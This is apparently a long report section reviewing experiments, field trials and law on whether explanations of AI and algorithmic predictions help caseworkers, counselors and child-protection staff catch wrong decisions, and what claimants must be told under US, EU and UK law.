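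The evidence on large mistakes shows that a person can understand a formula and still miss a case it doesn't fit. That evidence comes mainly from one invented apartment, so it doesn't show that readable models usually make people less alert. For Ruth's claim, a note that this employer pays every two weeks might help a caseworker more than seeing the full eligibility formula. An agency could also ask caseworkers to record the pay period from the pay stub before they see the system's entry.

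### Fluent reasons from language models

A language model can explain its prediction in ordinary sentences, which people find easier to read than a chart of weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by asking 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, supplied predictions that were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Depending on their group, participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

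Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. With the prediction alone, participants showed some ability to tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones, and the explanations weakened that ability. Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned this last analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions but didn't produce the most agreement, contrary to the researchers' expectation that more persuasion would increase reliance.

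A newer experiment found a gain in accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and written specifications, and the researchers chose cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw an explanation, and some also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

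| What participants saw | Followed the advice when it was right (r) | Overrode it when it was wrong (w) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate conclusions | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate conclusions and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points without the separate conclusions and by 3.8 points with them. The combined effect only just reached statistical significance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Instead, participants agreed more often with advice that was usually right, and every group would have made more correct decisions by always agreeing.

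A conflict between the separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications made no difference to people's decisions, although it might have warned them to look more closely. When the two conclusions matched, people followed the advice more, even though the researchers had arranged the cars so that a match was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A caseworker could similarly be reassured when two parts of a system agree on a claimant's income, even if both had misread the same pay stub.

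The effect of such a display on accuracy depends on how often the system is right. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, r rose by 9.6 points and w fell by 8.4. If people reacted the same way to other systems, the fuller display would reduce the number of correct decisions whenever the system was right less than about 47% of the time. Only about 32% of the people Rotterdam's model picked had broken a rule. For flags like those, the fuller display would lower the share of correct decisions by roughly 2.6 points, because staff would wrongly suspect more claimants. People may, however, learn to distrust a system that is wrong so often.

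In the earlier invented example, the readable model beat the black box only if people acted on at least 31% or 39% of the visible errors, depending on the assumptions. The used-car buyers overrode 35% to 44% of wrong advice, close to those thresholds, and the rate was lowest when they were given the most explanation. They also overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, a drawback that the example left out.

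### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance is not inevitable. On their account, which Casolin and colleagues summarize, people decide whether to check a system by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation therefore gives them a reason to check if it makes mistakes easy to see, but not if it is as hard to work through as the original problem. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more when a correct answer paid more. Much of this work used mazes, where checking a proposed route is far easier than finding one.

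The argument amounts to a simple inequality. A person who cares only about her own costs will check if:

q × d × L > c

The time a caseworker can expect to save by checking a system's decision is the chance that the system is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the mistake and by the time the mistake would take up. Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of claims, a check finds 80% of the errors, and an error that comes back on appeal takes up an hour of the caseworker's time. Each check then saves her 4.8 minutes on average. A ten-minute search through the file would take longer than that, but it would be worth spending one minute on a screen that shows the pay stub next to the figure the system took from it.

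That calculation assumes that every error comes back to the caseworker. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, the expected saving falls to about half a minute, and even the quick check takes longer than it saves. Ruth loses months of food assistance because of the mistake, but the caseworker has to spend the time looking for it. Better explanations can reduce c, but only the agency can make the caseworker's L resemble Ruth's. *Computer Says No* (2021), a review of research on decision support in organizations, reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information.

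Three experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest how much the effect of explanations depends on the task. In the first, 27 people attempted visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel from a pattern. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation increased only their confidence. In the second, with 100 people and similar puzzles, no form of explanation significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

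In the third, 80 people answered LSAT questions with the help of ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and people who also saw its reasons got 72.5% right. Unlike the used-car buyers, those who saw the reasons did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They followed 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% without reasons, and when it was wrong they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%.

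A likely explanation is that readers can check a written argument about a written question line by line, because every premise is on the page, while a verbal description of a visual pattern leaves them to redo most of the puzzle. But each group had only 20 people, so the second improvement amounts to 38 corrected errors out of 80 compared with 22 out of 80. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, which suggests that one of them was copied by mistake.

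The type of task can't fully explain the difference either, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people worse at handling the AI's mistakes. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and a person had written them to support the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A short, competent argument for a wrong answer gives the reader few flaws to notice. Cohen and colleagues also compared reasons with a bare answer, whereas Bansal and colleagues compared them with an answer and a confidence score, and a low score is already a warning. The older experiment is the more reliable of the two because it had about 100 people in each group.

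Together, the experiments suggest that explanations help most when a person can compare them with evidence she already has and would recognize the right answer if she saw it. For example, she can do both when a system flags a wage entry that doesn't match the pay stub. But no document shows what will happen next year, so she can do neither with a predicted 60% risk that an applicant will stay unemployed, even if the system lists the features behind the prediction. Marusich and colleagues used predictions of student grades and incomes, which are closer to the risk score than to the flag.

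### Experiments with professionals and officials

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested how people in the Netherlands use advice in a public-sector decision. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert. In studies with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers concluded that there was no automation bias, a tendency to defer to machines in particular. People could still have trusted both sources too much.

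In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. If caseworkers do the same, human oversight will remove fewer errors for the claimants whom a biased model already treats worse. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. None of the three studies tested explanations.

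The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had each participant pick one job or loan applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group decided without AI advice. Another got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got it from a "generic" model that used both and favored men and Germans. Both models came with LIME explanations, so the screen could show a plus sign beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female".

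The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it just as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favored women. Those who used the fair model favored neither men nor women, while those who used the generic model favored men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

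The participants often overrode the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute many of the overrides to the professionals' own preferences, such as favoring applicants from their own country. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

This study can't clearly show whether explanations help people notice discrimination, because everyone who saw a model also saw an explanation. Participants also had a reason to accept any discrimination they noticed, since their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed and most of them would have earned more by following either model than they did from their own choices. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its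 guidelines. A caseworker who sees that a score depends on something unfair may likewise assume that the agency wants it to.

### Would caseworkers behave like paid participants?

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Bansal and colleagues paid participants $0.05 for each correct judgment of a review, plus bonuses for high scores. A caseworker knows the rules and may have seen hundreds of biweekly pay stubs, so she could catch errors that a novice would miss. She can also check another document or call the claimant, while participants usually had only what was on the screen.

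Other differences make errors harder to catch at an agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, and a benefit file is more complex than a beer review. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews so that every question had a clear answer, but an agency can't discard its ambiguous claims. Participants in their study and in Marusich and colleagues' study were also told after each decision whether it was right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. A caseworker who wrongly refuses Ruth may never learn of the mistake. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said this lack of feedback was a problem in their own work and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

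Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in a working eligibility system. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, 25% of the cars and 40% of Cohen and colleagues' questions. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and caseworkers override its right and wrong decisions at the same rates as the best group of used-car buyers overrode their advice. They would correct about 18 of the 50 errors but also reverse about 215 of the 950 right decisions, raising the total number of mistakes from 50 to 247.

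Caseworkers would probably override an accurate system less often than that, but they might then look less closely and miss more of the 50 errors. An agency could limit the damage by having caseworkers name the document or fact that contradicts the system whenever they override it. The pay stub would still be enough to reverse Ruth's refusal, and overrides based only on a hunch would become rarer. This requirement would work better for eligibility decisions than for risk scores, where there is often no document to name.

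## What do trials with working caseworkers show?

The field trial that comes closest to testing explanations in benefit administration took place at a public employment service in a European Union country from October 2019 to June 2020. Counselors there judged each new jobseeker's risk of being out of work for a year or more. All of them saw a model's risk score, and about half also saw an explanation of it. On average, the explanations barely changed the quality of their decisions. But counselors with explanations made worse decisions about jobseekers the model rated as high risk, especially when the explanation contradicted something they believed.

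### Explanations at an employment service

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a black-box XGBoost model rated each jobseeker's risk of staying unemployed as low, medium or high. At three job centers, 77 counselors saw this rating and the probability behind it. At three others, 79 counselors also saw the six facts to which SHAP gave the most weight. For a high rating, these were the six that had raised the risk the most. Counselors then kept the rating or replaced it with their own, and stated how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

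To find beliefs that conflicted with the model, they studied the centers without explanations. Counselors there tended to lower the ratings of people with a college education, while the model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk. The researchers then analyzed the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high. Adding up the coefficients in their regressions gives these effects of the explanations on the share of correct final assessments, in percentage points:

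| | College education not among the six facts | College education among the six facts |
|---|---|---|
| All high ratings | −3.5 | −13.9 |
| Counselor kept the high rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counselor overrode it | +2.3 | −19.2 |

In the left-hand column, the overall loss is larger than the loss in either row below it, probably because counselors with explanations overrode more high ratings, and an override was much less likely to be right than a rating they kept.

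Counselors had some basis for their optimism about graduates. At the centers without explanations, the high ratings that counselors overrode were right 43 percentage points less often than those they kept, but the gap was only about 16 points when college education was one of the six main facts. At the centers with explanations, the gap in these college cases was almost 28 points. The explanations may also have changed which ratings counselors overrode, so the 16-point and 28-point gaps may not be based on comparable cases.

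Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew counselors' attention to the one fact they disagreed with and away from the others. For example, a 58-year-old graduate who left her last job by mutual agreement might get a high rating partly because of her age and the way she left. A counselor who sees "college education" listed as a risk may decide that the model is wrong, lower the rating and give too little thought to her age.

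The counselors doubted the model because one of its patterns looked odd, but that pattern held up better than their own belief. Such doubt is often sensible. Developers were right to distrust a model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. Wan and colleagues note that an organization can't know in advance whether the model or the people will be right in such a conflict. The pandemic also reached Europe partway through the trial and probably made it harder for many of these jobseekers to find work, so optimistic predictions may have been wrong more often than in a normal year.

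But explanations that agreed with counselors' beliefs did more to raise their confidence. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, identified seven facts, such as age and receipt of a social integration subsidy, that best accounted for the counselors' own ratings. Seeing an explanation that included at least four of these facts raised counselors' confidence by 0.28 points more than seeing one that included none. Yet a match doesn't make the prediction more likely to be right, since the model and the counselor may be relying on the same poor predictor. If two jobseekers have the same high risk and there is one training place, the counselor may give it to the person whose explanation looks more familiar.

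Across the whole trial, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that explanations slightly raised confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. This is compatible with the 2024 analysis because that analysis covers only high ratings. The losses there may have been too few to affect the average, or small gains elsewhere may have offset them. Still, a mistaken override is most likely to deprive someone of support they need when the rating is high.

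### How much can six job centers show?

The service's software couldn't assign explanations to individual counselors, so the researchers randomized whole job centers, which greatly weakens the evidence. There are only 20 ways to choose three centers out of six. Even if all three centers with explanations had done worse than the other three, a split that clean, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance 10% of the time. A comparison of whole centers therefore couldn't have met the usual 5% standard of significance, however large the effect.

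The published significance levels treat the 5,728 cases as separate pieces of evidence, and Wan and colleagues report no adjustment for the fact that cases from one center share the same managers and local labor market. The usual correction multiplies the standard error of a difference between centers by:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per center, about 955, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between centers. If ρ were 1%, the standard error would more than triple, and the 3.5-point loss would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The centers also differed in size. One handled 62% of registrations at the three centers without explanations, so the comparison group was mostly a single office.

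The researchers argue that counselors at different centers are comparable. They add that confidence rose more when the explanation matched counselors' beliefs more closely, which a general difference between centers wouldn't produce. Similarly, a center that was worse at judging risk would do worse with graduates and non-graduates alike, so the additional 10.4-point loss when college education was on the list is stronger evidence of harm from explanations than the 3.5-point loss. A local collapse in graduate jobs could still explain the additional loss. The trial gives good reason to suspect that explanations can harm decisions and no sign that they improved them, but its estimates of the size of the harm aren't reliable.

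### Right and wrong suggestions from a chatbot

Caseworkers at charities help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. If they give a wrong answer, an entitled person may never apply. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbot suggestions affect caseworkers' answers. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the topics on common errors in SNAP cases, so the questions were meant to be difficult.

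Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers set in advance the share that were correct, from 53% to 100%. The experiment varied the chatbot's accuracy but not its explanations, so it can't show whether reasons or citations would have helped caseworkers spot a wrong suggestion.

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% right) scored 57%. Those with the most accurate (96% to 100% right) scored 76%, far less than they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right got only 65%.

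The caseworkers were poor at judging how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimates was close to zero (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant change in agreement as the chatbot got better or worse. Years of experience were only weakly related to the caseworkers' scores.

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. The table covers the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column shows how accurate a chatbot would have to be for caseworkers to do at least as well with it as without it, if they reacted to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

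| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The 81% figure for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four questions. But the pattern makes sense, because a wrong suggestion can mislead the majority who knew the answer to an easy question, whereas most people would have got a hard question wrong anyway. A charity that measured only the average improvement could miss this harm.

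A real chatbot may not comfortably exceed the higher threshold. The chatbot that inspired the experiment, which the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On a subset of 89 questions, its accuracy was 85% in multiple-choice form but 76% when the questions were open-ended, which is closer to how caseworkers would ask them. The chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, but the questions that are easy for a language model may not be the ones that are easy for a caseworker.

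On the job, caseworkers could also look up the rule, which the researchers had asked them not to do. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether exact quotations from policy documents improve accuracy. Nava's chatbot already links its answers to their sources. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by Nava and the researchers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. The report's estimate of a 40% improvement in accuracy appears to come from the experiment with prepared suggestions, where accuracy rose from 49% without suggestions to 70% across all the chatbots, a relative increase of about 43%. The estimate doesn't measure how accurately caseworkers answered clients during the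 pilot.

### Wrong scores in child protection

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model that gives hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. After the model's launch in August 2016, the county discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often by entering a zero where the family had a record. As a result, staff had seen wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones to study how staff responded to the wrong scores.

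Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They did less well when the fault had inflated a score, and were clearly less likely to investigate families with inflated scores only in the highest band. The highest scores also carried a "mandatory" label, so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all families with that label and 57% of those who had it by mistake.

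Some of those 57% may have deserved an investigation for other reasons. But inflated scores are the more worrying error for a benefits agency, because they can lead it to investigate an innocent claimant. Allegheny's staff were better at finding families the model had scored too low than at sparing families it had scored too high.

The hotline staff saw no explanation of the score and none of the values used to calculate it. But they had the information from the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. They could correct for a wrong score without realizing it was wrong, because anyone who gives a score limited weight and also reads the file will tend to follow the file when the two disagree. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a separate source of information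 than for the staff's ability to detect the model's mistakes.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also leaves open how an explanation would have affected staff decisions. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, since a zero beside "previous reports" would look obviously wrong to someone with a thick file on the family. Or staff might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. The paper raises both possibilities, but a retrospective study can't show which would have happened.

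A randomized trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence that staff can use an unexplained score well. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

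Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). A combined index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams with access to the score made better choices about which families to visit, but the agency didn't carry out more investigations or investigate high-scoring children more often. The improvement was greatest for complex reports, including those that workers had said they were unsure about.

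The statistical evidence for these benefits is modest. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and no single kind showed a statistically significant fall at the 5% level. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in disparities between groups of children. The researchers have since traced that result to an error involving a software command, and the estimated reductions are no longer distinguishable from zero.

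The trial also suggests why an unexplained score could help. The model relied mainly on a family's past contact with the agency and didn't use the new allegation. Workers knew this, so they could combine the score with the allegation. Their training included examples of when the score should not decide the matter. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet state law required an investigation. Notes from the team meetings suggest that, with the history already summarized, workers paid more attention to family structure and recent changes.

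The model was a logistic regression, which is an interpretable type, but its inputs were selected from several hundred candidates, and an agreement between its designers and the county kept the selection secret. The model was therefore a black box to the workers, although they understood its purpose and limits. The trial didn't compare this arrangement with a fully explained score, so an explanation might have helped them further.

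MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports that the child welfare screeners who worked with the researchers wanted to know why the model's prediction differed from their own, rather than see the usual list of important facts. They were less interested in how the model worked. Unclear names for the inputs confused them even when the model was simple. The employment counselors could see from their lists that college education had raised a jobseeker's risk, but not why graduates at that service tended to stay unemployed. Wan and colleagues recommend giving counselors this background and telling them which assessments turned out to be wrong. The counselors in the trial never received that feedback.

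### When staff know something the model doesn't

Having more information than the model doesn't guarantee better overrides. Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should join a support program and which should search for work on their own. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, caseworkers see the recommendation beside a ranked list of 10 relevant factors. They also meet the jobseeker, usually once and remotely, and can override the recommendation.

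*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) estimated what would have happened in 2022 if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. The booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random, so differences between caseworkers' results mostly reflected their decisions. If programs go to the jobseekers who need them most, those left to search alone should be the ones who can find work without help. The employment rate among those left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been under the algorithm's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure, and overrides also lowered overall employment.

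Poor judgment explains only part of this. Some caseworkers overrode program recommendations because they thought the person would soon find work, and on average they identified such people better than chance. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably also pursuing other aims. For example, the algorithm recommended programs to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers offset this by sending more native Swedes to programs, which lowered employment among native Swedes and made no difference to immigrants.

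The Swedish agency requires caseworkers to record a reason when they depart from a recommendation for a specific program. They can write that the person is likely to find work soon, which a supervisor can't check until months later. A rule that accepts such predictions may add paperwork without improving overrides.

Evidence from Belgium is more favorable to staff. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* that counselors in Flanders appeared to have valuable information about jobseekers that the risk score lacked. Rambjer's results don't contradict this, since a caseworker can know something useful and still give it too much weight or use it for a different purpose. The child protection workers had an easier task in one respect, because they knew the Colorado model didn't include the new allegation,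 while a counselor with a bad feeling about a jobseeker can't easily tell whether the model already accounts for its cause.

### Workload

None of these studies randomly varied staff caseloads, so the evidence on workload is indirect. In Colorado, teams had only minutes for each report. The score didn't significantly change how long they talked, but the researchers suggest that it let workers spend less effort looking up old records and more on the current allegation. This benefit depends on the agency letting staff keep the time the tool saves.

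A caseworker who handles 40 claims a day and takes five minutes to compare each one with the original documents needs 3 hours and 20 minutes for these checks. If her agency raises her load to 60 claims because the software has made her faster, the checks take five hours, and she will probably skip some. She then has less chance to find out when she should override the system, even though she still has the authority to do so.

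In the chatbot experiment, some caseworkers' attention lapsed even though no clients were waiting. Thirty-seven percent of participants failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because they thought this was closer to real working conditions. They also warn that citations will help only staff who have the time and motivation to follow them. The chatbot's suggestions saved hardly any time, as caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

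### Targets and blame

Caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg understood an algorithm's predictions and acted on them, but not in the way the employment service had intended. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports on a trial with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. The algorithm predicted how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their cases. This design is much stronger than randomizing six offices because it compares jobseekers who had the same caseworker.

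The service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but they gave more attention to people predicted to be unemployed only briefly. Caseworkers were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with these jobseekers, who then left unemployment faster than similar people whose caseworkers hadn't seen the prediction. The effect was greatest where the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

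Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves from blame. Swiss employment offices have a performance index, and supervisors discuss the results with staff. Without a prediction, a caseworker can plausibly say a slow case was hard. But if the algorithm has predicted that a jobseeker will find work within two months, a four-month spell looks like the caseworker's failure. She can reduce that risk by spending more time on the cases predicted to be easy. Caseworkers who hadn't seen predictions didn't put more effort into cases they considered easy, so a general habit of favoring easy cases can't explain the result. However, the experiment didn't vary how closely supervisors watched, so the role of blame remains an inference.

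The same pressure could affect a caseworker who reviews AI flags at a SNAP agency. If she dismisses a flag and an auditor later finds an overpayment, her supervisor can see that she was warned. If she accepts a wrong flag and denies benefits to an eligible household, the payment error rate doesn't count the mistake, and she may never hear about it unless the household appeals. She may therefore follow a flag she doubts. A clearer explanation could make her more certain that the flag is wrong, but her supervisor would still be more likely to notice a missed overpayment than a wrongful denial.

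## What must claimants be told, and can they use it?

If nobody at the agency catches a wrongful denial, the claimant has to catch it herself, often from a letter alone. American, European and British law each entitle her to some account of the decision. How useful that account is depends on whether it contains facts she can check and whether she can get anyone to act on them.

### Notice and a hearing in the United States

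The American duty comes from the Constitution, which forbids states from taking people's property without due process of law. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court extended this protection to welfare payments. New York City had been stopping families' payments after an internal review and offering a full hearing only later. The Court ruled that the hearing must come first, because a family wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while it waits.

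Before the hearing, the agency must send timely notice with detailed reasons. At the hearing, the claimant can give evidence, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer. The official who decides must rely only on the law and the evidence presented there, and must give reasons. If nobody at the hearing can explain a risk score, the claimant can't question it as she could question a witness.

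Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability payments before it held a hearing. It weighed what was at stake for the claimant, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Courts still use this test to decide how much procedure a claimant is due. The Court gave no formula, but the test amounts roughly to asking whether:

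harm from an error × reduction in the risk of error > cost of the extra safeguard

Suppose an agency denies 10,000 claims a year, and showing claimants the income figure it used would add $3 to the cost of each denial letter, or $30,000 a year. If this led the agency to correct 100 more wrongful denials, each of which would have cost a family $400 a month for four months, it would prevent $160,000 in losses. Judges don't literally do this calculation, and a month without food can harm a family by more than the value of the benefit.

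The Court thought errors were less likely in Mathews v. Eldridge than in Goldberg v. Kelly because disability decisions relied largely on standard medical reports. An agency that has never measured its model's errors can't argue that they are unlikely. In K.W. v. Armstrong, the Idaho budget case, evidence of bad data helped the claimants win.

Both Supreme Court cases concerned people already receiving benefits. The Court has never settled whether the Constitution also protects new applicants such as Ruth, although most lower courts that have considered it have held that it does. Either way, federal SNAP rules give her 90 days to ask for a hearing. But rejected applicants have to wait for the hearing decision without benefits, while people whose benefits are about to stop can usually keep them until the decision if they ask for a hearing in time.

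### Data protection rights in Europe and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A country can authorize such decisions by law, as many do for benefits, if the law includes suitable safeguards. People subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An agency might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a similar arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise,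 only the bank would owe her an explanation, and it would not know how the score worked.

The case was about a loan, so how far it applies to benefits is partly a matter of inference. It would probably matter most where staff rarely depart from a score. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* reports that Sweden's employment service told caseworkers to follow the algorithm's recommendations in most cases, and that they had to contact a special working group if they wanted to overrule a refusal. Some were reluctant to try because the group seldom allowed exceptions. The ruling is harder to apply to a score that leads only to a closer look at a file, since a court would also have to decide whether an investigation affects a claimant seriously enough.

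In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator instead of simply refusing, as Idaho had at first. The court or regulator would then weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the protection of the trade secret.

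In Europe, Ruth would gain more from the older right to see the data an agency holds about her and have mistakes corrected, because she would then see the $6,500 figure. But the agency has a month to answer such a request, or up to three if the request is complex. In Germany, for example, a claimant normally has one month to object to a benefit decision, so the answer could arrive after the deadline.

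Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows fully automated decisions, which were previously restricted, but an organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". British courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling when they interpret those words, but they don't have to follow it.

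### The AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it wouldn't apply to Robodebt's division of a yearly income by 26, despite the harm that calculation did.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The staff who oversee a system should be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output and override it. Agencies must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it, and tell claimants that they are using it. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

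These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that would enforce the rules. The standards organizations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have since updated.

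Older systems may have more time to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) puts the final deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities at August 2030. An agency that launched a system in 2027 and didn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for about three years before these duties applied.

| Duty or right | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Applies |
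| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI | Applies, but in a weaker form than before |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | Applies |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed |
| Telling claimants that a high-risk system is in use | Postponed |
| Assessing effects on people's rights | Postponed |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | Apparently in force, but its effect is unclear |

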